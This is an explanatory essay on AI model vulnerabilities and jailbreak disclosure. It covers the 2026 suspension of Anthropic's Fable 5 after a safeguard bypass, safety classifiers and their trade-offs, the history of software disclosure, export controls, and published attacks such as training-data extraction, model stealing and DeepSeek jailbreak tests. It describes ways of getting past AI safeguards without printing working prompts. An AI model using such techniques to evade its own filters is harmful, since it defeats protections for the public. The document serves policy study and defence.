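# How Research on Weaknesses in AI Models Prompts Government Action: Disclosure, Dual Use and Cyberattack Capability

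## What a model vulnerability is and how flaws are reported

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company switched both models off for every customer. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

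A model vulnerability is a reproducible weakness in an AI model or its safeguards that someone could exploit. Safeguards are the training, filters, access rules and monitoring a developer uses to prevent misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past them. Most customs for reporting jailbreaks come from software security, where researchers have reported flaws to manufacturers for decades, but these customs only partly fit AI models.

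### How a jailbreak differs from a software flaw

A typical software flaw is a programmer's mistake. Someone can identify the faulty lines, correct them and send users a patch that stops attacks using the flaw. In *Securing AI*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) wrote that many security professionals think of vulnerabilities this way. They argued that machine learning seldom fits this picture, because data shape a model's behaviour and there is rarely a faulty line to correct.

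Developers train a language model to refuse some requests by giving it examples of requests to answer and requests to decline. The model learns a boundary between the two from these examples, and nobody writes that boundary down. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that training only approximates the boundary. Some dangerous requests, suitably worded, will therefore fall on the permitted side.

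The same jailbreak prompt can also fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If a technique worked 1% of the time and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and each one gives the developer's monitoring another chance to detect the attack, but the calculation shows why a useful report includes a success rate and a cost as well as a transcript of one success.

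Some jailbreaks work on models from more than one company. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a clearing house for security flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, documented two in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Each worked, with almost the same wording, on chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, DeepSeek and others. A bug in one firm's code rarely appears in a rival's unless the two share a component, but here companies that had trained their own models had the same weakness.

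The repair differs most. Anthropic explained at the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so Fable 5 also has the hacking ability of Mythos 5, but its safeguards restrict access to it. In response to the June finding, the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter blocks one way of reaching the hacking ability but does not remove it from the model.

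Partial repairs have a long history in machine learning. Lohn and Hoffman cite a competition to harden image-recognition systems against subtly altered pictures. The winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, it needed extra training on over a billion images, and the same sorts of alteration still fooled it more than half the time. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, sorts the weaknesses of generative AI into 31 classes. It concludes that most differ fundamentally from software flaws, many can be only partly patched, and some can persist from one model version to the next.

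This contrast can be exaggerated. In conventional computing, the Spectre and Meltdown flaws lay in hardware, and their fixes arrived late and slowed computers down. Some jailbreaks, meanwhile, are not slow to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, also describe, without endorsing, the view that the mechanism hardly matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database or a language model. That view is persuasive for data leaks but less useful for jailbreaks, where nobody breaks into anything. The model gives an answer that its developer wanted it to withhold, and how serious that is depends on the answer.

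### Universal and narrow jailbreaks, and the cost of blocking them

A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks, while a narrow one unlocks only one or a few. CNAS's example of a universal jailbreak is the "Do Anything Now" text from ChatGPT's early days, which users could attach to almost any request, whether about weapons, hacking or sexual content.

A claim that nobody has found a "universal" jailbreak means little without a definition of the term, which is a matter of convention. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters, reports that testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking one system, and no attack drew answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. Under that definition, an attack that got such answers to seven of the eight would not have been universal.

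The filters in that paper are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. In the version the paper describes, a lightweight check monitors the main model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to computing costs. On Fable 5, a weaker Claude model usually answers blocked requests instead.

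A classifier can miss an attack or block a harmless request, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. The table shows the trade-off with invented numbers for a model that receives 100,000 harmless requests and 100 attacks in a day.

| Illustration | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks as a share of everything blocked |
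|---|---|---|---|
| Small safety margin | 10 | 100 | 47% |
| Large safety margin | 1 | 5,000 | 2% |

The larger margin stops nine more attacks but also rejects 4,900 more harmless requests, or about 540 for each additional attack stopped. That tradeoff would not be worthwhile if the worst outcome were a slightly better phishing email, but it might be if an attack could shut down a hospital's network.

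Actual rates vary. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of live traffic. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than at any earlier launch, and reported that the model's classifiers, which cover biology and chemistry as well as hacking, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 handed over to the weaker model on roughly 8% of benchmark tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because they are shares of different things (live traffic, user sessions and benchmark tasks).

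Developers can also ease the trade-off by building a classifier that distinguishes the two kinds of request more accurately. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic reports that it rewrote its classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses and retrained it. This cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, while still blocking most professional biology research. The trade-off has eased less for security work. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers the current Fable 5.2, Anthropic warns users to expect frequent switching even on routine cybersecurity tasks.

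When a classifier has a large safety margin, a jailbreak that gets past it may yield only an answer that the developer had blocked out of caution. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in that category. The reasoning is sound, but Anthropic both set the margin and judged which jailbreaks fell within it.

### Dual use and capability gain

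Classifiers struggle with security requests because so much security work is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. For example, an engineer who suspects a flaw in a mail server searches the code for it, then writes a short program that triggers it, to prove to the server's makers that the danger is real. When the patch arrives, the engineer runs the program again to check that it now fails. An attacker needs the same search and much the same program, and can also run the program to find servers that haven't been patched. Attackers can also use the patch to locate the flaw, by comparing the old code with the new.

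In a draft framework that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, the company sorts security requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as building ransomware;
- high-risk dual use, such as writing code that exploits a flaw;
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other models can already find;
- benign work, such as fixing a known bug.

Professional testers do high-risk work every day. Anthropic writes that they differ from intruders in who they are and whose permission they have, and that a prompt is poor evidence of either. The company therefore blocks high-risk work for everyone on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

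The boundary between the two dual-use groups depends partly on capability gain, also called uplift, which is what a finding lets an attacker do beyond what available tools already allow. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell before anyone else, it would have given attackers something no other tool offered. The same behaviour today would provide no uplift, because scanners already detect the flaw.

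Without this comparison, an official shown a transcript of a model finding a flaw cannot tell whether a free scanner would have found it too. But the baseline rises with each new release, so a series of small improvements could add up to a large gain for attackers without any single one looking large. Attackers also benefit if a model does in an hour what used to take a specialist a week, even when the result is nothing new, so Anthropic's draft counts speeding up experts as a gain. Attempts to score the severity of jailbreaks depend heavily on how they set this baseline.

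### Coordinated disclosure

People who find software flaws usually report them through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and publish after the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the steps that follow the discovery of a flaw.

1. **Private report.** The finder writes to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if necessary.
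2. **Confirmation.** The vendor checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against others.
3. **Fix.** The vendor prepares and tests a patch or a workaround, and the reporter confirms that it works.
4. **Publication.** The parties publish an advisory describing the flaw and the remedy.
5. **Deployment.** Organisations that run the software install the fix.

These steps also have a deadline. CERT/CC plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, or on another date negotiated with the reporter, according to its *Overview of the Coordination Process*. The news site Tech Brew gives 90 days as the typical period. The deadline gives the vendor time to work on a fix and stops it from suppressing the report.

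Several of these steps change when the flaw is in a model. Confirming a jailbreak takes repeated runs on the right version. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that most reporting forms identify the model only by name, although developers also need the version and the means of access. The fix has no obvious end point, since someone must decide what blocking rate is good enough. Deployment, however, can be almost instant. Lohn and Hoffman expected the burden of protection to shift from vendors to users, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can change the classifier for everybody at once. It cannot do this for a model that people have already downloaded.

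CERT/CC's 2025 notice illustrates problems with the procedure. The organisation notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published the notice on 25 April. The first five companies had 50 days' warning, while X had 17. The notice includes a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak and denied that it was an architectural vulnerability.

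Someone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. The developer is the natural first choice, but 36% of the 264 AI vendors whose policies Piao and colleagues examined had no disclosure channel. Jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, compared with 90% for model extraction, a way of copying a model. Longpre and colleagues observe that if a jailbreak affects several companies, the finder generally has to report it to each one separately. Some developers pay for reports through bug bounties, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that many of these come with confidentiality agreements that can keep a researcher from speaking about a flaw even after it is fixed. A finder can also go to a coordinator, to a government or straight to the public.

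Researchers also decide how much detail to publish. They can announce that a weakness exists, describe the technique in general terms, or post the exact prompt. A bare announcement gives attackers little, but it leaves other researchers almost nothing to check. Posting the exact prompt lets anyone verify the claim or exploit the weakness. Waiting for a fix before posting it lowers the risk but does not remove it, since the same prompt may still work on another company's model.

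### Model weaknesses, software flaws and misuse

Public discussion often fails to distinguish between a weakness in a model, a software flaw that a model has found, and actual misuse. Each requires different evidence and action by different people.

The AI developer is responsible for repairing a weakness in its model, such as either of the jailbreaks in CERT/CC's notice. Demonstrating a weakness shows what someone could do with it but is not evidence that anyone has done so.

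When a model finds a software flaw, whoever maintains the software is responsible for it. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had used Claude to find and disclose 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about 12%. Some patches have probably gone uncounted, but the gap suggests that models now find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. None of the 5,087 flaws is in Claude itself. Anthropic handles them under a policy for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities, which generally doesn't cover reports that outside researchers send to Anthropic about its own systems. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is a comparable policy for flaws in other companies' software.

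Misuse is an event, and Longpre and colleagues reserve the word "incident" for something that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention Russian cybercriminals who used jailbreaks, and reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Proof of misuse comes from account records, seized material or victims, and the remedy may be a ban or an arrest. Misuse does not always involve a jailbreak, since a model may answer a harmful request that looks ordinary.

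One document can cover both a weakness in a model and flaws in software. The June finding concerned a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which is a weakness in the model, and the technique produced a list of software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed as minor and previously known. Neither that statement nor Kahn's report mentions anyone using the technique in an attack.

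## Before 2025: publishing flaws in software and in early language models

### From secrecy to deadlines

The deadlines that researchers now apply to AI models come from a long dispute over who decides when a software flaw becomes public. CERT/CC, which opened in 1988, generally kept reports confidential in its early years until the manufacturer had a fix, and many manufacturers were slow to produce one. From 1993, frustrated researchers could post full details of flaws to a mailing list called Bugtraq, whether or not a patch existed.

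Full disclosure means posting everything about a flaw at once. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, describe its premise that vendors patch faster when the public knows about a flaw. Most people in the debate agreed that publication would also bring more attacks, and supporters counted on those attacks to make vendors hurry. The sceptical paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* reports no good data showing that embarrassment leads vendors to write more secure software.

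For over a decade, Google's researchers let each vendor choose when to make a flaw public. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some vendors never fixed the flaw. Project Zero, the team Google set up in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, therefore adopted a 90-day deadline. It sends the vendor a detailed technical report and publishes the report when the deadline passes, even if there is no patch.

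In February 2015, Google (2015) applied the 90-day deadline to the rest of the company and described it as a middle course. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, allowed 120 days, while CERT/CC allowed 45. Google also added a 14-day grace period after the deadline. If a vendor scheduled a patch for that period, Google would wait for its release before publishing the flaw.

Later changes gave users more time to install a patch before the flaw was published. At first, Google published a flaw as soon as a fix came out. From January 2020, its Project Zero team waited the full 90 days by default, as Security Magazine reported, and since 2021 it has waited 30 days after a fix. Attackers quickly work out a flaw from its patch, so the team doesn't wait longer. When attackers are already using a flaw, Google gives the vendor only seven days.

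By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had applied the 90-day deadline to 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them, about 4%, without a patch. Since the 14-day grace period began, vendors had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. Google had made ten exceptions, and the longest, at 216 days, was for the hardware flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

These figures show that vendors usually meet the deadline, but not how fast they would have been without one. Google's best evidence of the deadline's effect is a seven-year comparison in which one vendor's response time improved by 40%. Google acknowledges that some vendors prioritize Project Zero's reports over reports without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for bugs that other people reported.

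### Faster patches and more attacks

Ashish Arora and colleagues provided more direct evidence on patching in 2010, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They compared flaws before and after disclosure, and estimated that disclosure raised the chance that a vendor without a patch would release one at any given moment nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than makers of closed software.

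Suppose a vendor has a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, so the average wait is 50 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 5%, the average wait falls to 20 days. These numbers are invented, and the real effect is harder to isolate because a flaw that becomes public early may also be easy to find and fix. Bilge and Dumitras note that theoretical models of vendors' incentives, including one by Arora's group, had led to opposite conclusions about whether patches promptly follow disclosure.

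A patch protects only the people who install it. Bilge and Dumitras cite research showing that a typical Windows user of the period had to manage 14 separate update mechanisms. Attackers can exploit the delay before users install a patch, and the two researchers set out to measure how much attackers do this.

They studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it becomes public. They used records that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers between 2008 and 2011. They identified malicious files that Symantec's products linked to known flaws, then searched the download history for the same files. If a file had appeared on a computer before the flaw became public, attackers had been using the flaw as a zero-day.

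The search found 18 such flaws, 11 of which had no earlier record of use in zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, they reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

The upper figure could partly reflect a change in measurement, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. The 18 flaws were also unusual because attackers had already built working tools for them, which other criminals could copy. The study does not compare these flaws with similar ones that stayed secret, or separate the effect of an announcement from the effect of the patch that often came with it.

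Even with those reservations, measurement alone is unlikely to explain an increase this large, and the number of distinct malicious files also rose steeply. The finding supports giving vendors time to prepare a patch before publication. It gives less support to permanent secrecy, because in each of these cases someone was already exploiting the flaw before the public knew about it.

Google Project Zero argues that its own release of a small number of unfixed flaws makes little short-term difference to attackers. A typical report covers only one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably find a substitute for that flaw. This argument can be consistent with the Symantec data, because a technical report that needs months of further work is much less useful to a criminal than a working tool. The amount of detail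 and finished code in a publication may matter as much as its date.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

The case for a deadline also depends on how likely somebody else is to find the flaw. A vendor could take its time fixing a flaw that nobody else would ever find, but every week of delay is dangerous if attackers are likely to find it within a month. Governments face a version of this question when their intelligence agencies find flaws. In the United States, officials follow a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which they weigh the value of using a flaw against the value of getting it patched.

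*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) is a RAND study of 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The exploits covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a private research group that served as a stand-in for a government hacking unit. RAND checked how many of the underlying flaws had since become public. To calculate rediscovery rates, it divided the period into intervals, found the share of secret flaws that became public in each, and took the median.

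| Length of interval | Share of the group's secret flaws that others found and made public |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.87% |
| 1 year | 5.7% |
| 14 years | 40% |

The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, while another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Fewer than one in a hundred would have become public during a 90-day wait. Taken at face value, these rates weaken the claim that attackers will soon find whatever a researcher has found.

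But an enemy can find a flaw without the flaw becoming public, as *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) points out. A foreign intelligence service that found one of the 207 flaws would have kept it secret, and RAND would have counted the flaw as undiscovered. The public figures could also overstate how often rival services find the same flaws, because those services may search different software. The RAND study also doesn't cover theft. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, which let criminals use secret flaws without anyone having to rediscover them.

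A Harvard study, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), produced higher numbers. It estimated that 12.7% of flaws in the widely used software it examined had more than one discoverer. The figure was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system. This is a revised estimate. Soon after first publication, two of the researchers acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) that the study contained two mistakes.

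The RAND and Harvard results differ partly because different people were looking for the flaws. RAND studied flaws held by a secretive group of specialists, while Harvard's data included Chrome and Android, which attract many researchers seeking rewards. A flaw in popular software that many people are testing is therefore unlikely to stay secret for long. Delaying disclosure is less risky when the software is obscure or finding the flaw takes rare skill.

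### The Wassenaar controls on "intrusion software"

While researchers and vendors argued about when to publish flaws, governments began to treat knowledge of them as something to license. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2013) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use technology to put under export control. Its decisions do not bind anyone directly, and each member writes its own rules.

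Human rights campaigners pushed for a new control after the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, when it emerged that Western companies had sold surveillance software to repressive governments, which used it against dissidents. According to Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Britain and France responded by getting "intrusion software" added to the export control list in December 2013.

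The definition of intrusion software covered software that avoided detection by monitoring tools or defeated a device's protections, and that also either extracted data from the device or changed how a program ran so that it would carry out instructions from outside. The control applied to systems that generated, operated, delivered or communicated with intrusion software, and to "technology" for developing it, a term that in export law includes technical knowledge. It did not apply to intrusion software itself.

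The definition covered the products that had caused the scandal, such as the surveillance tools that the Italian company Hacking Team sold to police forces. But because it described what code did, it also covered the dual-use code that researchers write to demonstrate a flaw.

The US version made the problem concrete. In May 2015 the Commerce Department's export-control office published a draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Its main terms were:

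- Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions apart from some government uses.
- The control would cover commercial tools for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its own network, and proprietary research on flaws and how to exploit them.
- Officials would presume against a licence for any item with a zero-day exploit capability.
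- Applicants would have to hand over relevant source code if the bureau asked for it.

The draft's use of the word "proprietary" would have penalised coordinated disclosure but not full disclosure. US export rules generally do not cover published information, so a researcher could have posted a flaw on the internet without a licence, but might have needed one to send the same details privately to the foreign company that could fix it.

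The rule also affected people who never sent anything abroad. US law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A company in California with an Indian engineer on its security team might have needed a licence before colleagues could show that engineer an exploit. The bureau asked companies to estimate how many of these licence applications they would have to file. It estimated that the basic form would take 58 minutes to complete and said it did not know the rule's overall impact.

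The security companies Symantec and FireEye, independent researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, all objected. The companies said the definition covered ordinary security products, since antivirus software also hooks into other programs and changes how they run. Researchers said licences would delay the exchange of information about flaws. Under the deadlines described earlier, a licence that took a month would have used up most of CERT/CC's 45 days and far exceeded the seven days Google allows for a flaw already under attack.

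Some of the strongest supporters of controlling spyware shared the concern. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) said that the draft lacked "strong and clear protections" for security research. The bureau said it expected to issue broad licences to many users, which would have softened the effect. But researchers would still have depended on official discretion, and the Foundation thought that a published list of questions and answers meant to reassure them only added to the confusion.

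The Commerce Department withdrew the draft. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States would try to have the controls removed. According to Learn Export Compliance, the government also promised not to implement them in the meantime. That December the other members refused to agree even to narrower language.

A second attempt succeeded in December 2017, when US negotiators, with security specialists on the delegation, obtained several changes. The software control had covered everything that communicated with intrusion software, but now covered only products specially designed for its "command and control". Updates authorised by a system's owner were exempt. Most importantly for researchers, the controls on technology would "not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'", according to the new text quoted in The Register's *Infosec controls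 relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017). People could now send details of a flaw across a border to those responsible for fixing it, or share what they had learned from an attack in progress.

The revision left some problems in place. It kept the broad definition of intrusion software, and its exemptions applied to technology, so a finished testing tool could still need a licence. National authorities also kept the right to check that anyone relying on an exemption qualified for it. Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who took part in the talks, nevertheless called the progress "substantial and important" in The Hill.

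The United States did not adopt its own version until October 2021, in an interim rule that took effect the following March and included a special licence exception for cybersecurity exports. In its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), more than eight years after the original control, the Bureau of Industry and Security was still answering questions about how the exemption for disclosure affected an item's classification.

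The 2017 exemptions depend on the purpose of an exchange, because defence and attack could not be separated by what the code does. The episode also shows why comment periods are useful. The bureau noted in 2015 that it could have skipped one because the rule involved military and foreign affairs, but it asked for comments anyway and learned of the damage the rule would do before it took effect. In June 2026, Moussouris cited the Wassenaar controls again, in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, as a precedent for the harm she expected from the order on Anthropic's models.

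### China's rule on reporting to the state

China instead required companies to report flaws to the government, under regulations that three Chinese agencies issued in July 2021 and that took effect that September. A company that learns of a flaw in its network product must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers generally may not publish before a fix is available, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

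Log4Shell, the severe logging flaw, tested the rule within months. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found it and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the US non-profit that maintains the software, as coordinated disclosure standards call for. Chinese media reported in December 2021 that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

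A government that learns of flaws early can warn hospitals and power companies before criminals exploit them. It can also pass those flaws to its own hackers while other people's systems remain unpatched, and foreign critics object mainly to this. The American procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws raises similar suspicions, but it covers flaws that government agencies acquire and does not require private companies to report theirs.

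### GPT-2 and staged release

AI researchers took up the disclosure debate in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the larger versions. It feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news articles, product reviews and comments.

The company called this staged release and described it as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a phrase from software security. It released progressively larger versions in May and August 2019, and the full model in November. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). OpenAI said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

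Other researchers criticised the delay, also using arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) followed this exchange in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* and interviewed some of the people involved. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and published it to show that an attacker could do the same, so holding back the original was futile. One of them pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, whereas OpenAI took several. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first said that such models were not dangerous, but when his own team published one, he argued that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

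A team at the University of Washington built a model, Grover, specifically to generate fake news. They reasoned that defenders needed to study the threat and that a model good at writing false articles would also be good at detecting them. The team at first sent the largest version only to researchers who asked for it, then released it to everyone several months later.

OpenAI's analogy and its critics' were both loose. The worry was that GPT-2 would work as designed for people with bad intentions, not that it contained a bug for a vendor to repair. The months between releases gave society some time to prepare, but nobody spent them working on a patch.

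### Why publication may help defenders less in AI

Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford, asked whether publishing AI research would on balance reduce misuse or increase it. They proposed judging a publication by what it adds for attackers and for defenders, compared with what each side would have had without it.

1. **Attackers gain less if they would have obtained the knowledge regardless.** They might discover it themselves or learn it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the excuse that another researcher would soon have published the same thing, because everybody in a field could say so. They ask researchers to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow.
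2. **Attackers gain only what they can use.** A finished tool helps people with little skill, while an abstract insight helps only experts. The people who benefit most are those able to apply the knowledge but unable to discover it alone, a range that the authors call the "Goldilocks zone".
3. **Defenders gain if they learn something new and can act on it.** A warning about an unknown flaw is valuable. A warning about an obvious danger adds little, and even a useful warning achieves nothing when no good defence exists.
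4. **A defence has to reach everyone who needs it.** A company can change its own website in an afternoon, but replacing physical equipment across a country can take years.
5. **The answer can differ for each form of publication.** Researchers can release a general result, the full method, the code or a trained model, and can share some of these only with defenders.

Software flaws do well on this test. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. These conditions justify publishing the flaw once the vendor has had time to patch it.

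The same habits can work badly in other fields. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. The only simple remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing the locks in each building by hand. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, since a centrifuge design helps someone make a bomb without helping anyone build a better shelter.

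Shevlane and Dafoe argued that much misuse of AI resembles the lock more than the software bug. In their example, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that is very hard to change. Telling the public to distrust what it hears or reads may also lead people to stop believing true information.

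They considered detection as a substitute for a patch and found it less reliable than its supporters hoped. Attackers can test their output against a detector and keep only what gets through. When the Grover team filtered its model's articles this way, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many new examples. A detector for fake voices might also have to monitor everyone's calls, and would sometimes flag real voices as fake.

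The companies best placed to defend against AI misuse, such as large social networks, also employ many AI researchers and may learn of a danger without a publication, while small groups of attackers often need one. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security.

Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that their argument leaves out other benefits of open science, including outsiders' ability to see what AI laboratories are doing, so a publication could fail their test and still be worthwhile. They also acknowledge that it relies on general tendencies rather than measurements. Two students' reconstruction of GPT-2 suggests that, at least in 2019, secrecy only briefly delayed people with moderate skill and some computing power. On Shevlane and Dafoe's view, this is weaker evidence than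 it seems, because the students were rebuilding a model from a published description, which is easier than having the original idea.

For model vulnerabilities, the main question is whether step 4 favours the defender. No single organisation can correct the effects of fake text circulating through society, whereas a vendor dealing with a chatbot flaw controls the servers the chatbot runs on.

### Two disclosures to AI companies

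Two studies from 2023 and 2024 show how far a vendor's control of its servers helps it fix flaws. In both cases, the researchers told the companies before publishing. Neither finding let an attacker do much harm to the wider public, so the studies are better evidence about fixes than about the dangers of publication.

In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities found that they could make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data word for word. Some passages contained real people's contact details. The team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in fees. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave as a helpful assistant, which had hidden how much text the model had memorised.

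The team sent OpenAI its findings on 30 August and published them 90 days later, on 28 November. It took this interval from software security because AI had no established practice of its own. The field still has no common practice. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems in 2026 and found that nine allowed public disclosure.

In early December the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had started responding to the request used in the attack with a warning that it might break OpenAI's rules. The researchers had anticipated such a fix and explained that blocking one request stops one method of extraction but leaves the memorised text in the model. Removing that text would mean retraining the model with different data or methods.

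This supports Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about weaknesses that lie deep in a system. Publication still helped defenders more than attackers, even without a complete fix. Much of the recovered text was already on the public internet, which limited what attackers gained, and developers learned that their usual tests could miss memorisation.

The model-stealing work, which Carlini and another group of colleagues published in March 2024, exposed something closer to an ordinary software flaw. Companies that sell access to a language model keep its parameters secret. The team showed that carefully chosen queries could recover a model's final layer, the block of numbers that converts its internal calculations into a score for each possible next word. They recovered this layer from two of OpenAI's older, smaller models for under $20 and estimated that doing the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, then in wide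 use, would cost less than $2,000.

The researchers obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers and deleted the data afterwards. They notified every company whose service they knew to be vulnerable and waited about three months to publish the paper. By then, OpenAI and Google had changed their programming interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. The attack relied on detailed scores that the interfaces gave to customers, so the companies could restrict those scores without retraining any models. Some legitimate customers lost a useful feature as a result.

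Days after the paper appeared, a group at the University of Southern California published much the same discovery, which it had made independently. Going by RAND's figures, such a coincidence within a few months was unlikely. But those figures were based on a secretive group's exploits, and by 2024 many capable people were examining the same few commercial models.

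## 2025: published findings on DeepSeek and Claude, and how governments responded

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering and that rivalled OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in the United States within days. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its weights, or parameters, so anyone could download the model and run it on their own computers.

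Security companies began publishing reports of problems with DeepSeek in the last week of January, and governments began restricting it that week. Officials mostly gave other reasons for the restrictions, although the timing suggests that the findings caused them.

### Three findings about DeepSeek

Of the three findings that drew the most attention, only Cisco's concerned the model itself. On 31 January researchers from Cisco, the networking company, and the University of Pennsylvania reported testing R1 with 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful behaviours in categories such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program searched for a jailbreak for each request, and people helped check the results. The researchers set R1's "temperature" to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers and makes a test easier to repeat. The test cost less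 than $50.

R1 complied with all 50 requests. OpenAI's o1 complied with 26% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 36%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But Futurism reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 complied with 96%, so if each model faced the same 50 requests, R1 complied with only two more than Llama. The sample was also small enough that a model that refused one such request in twenty would still comply with all 50 about 8% of the time.

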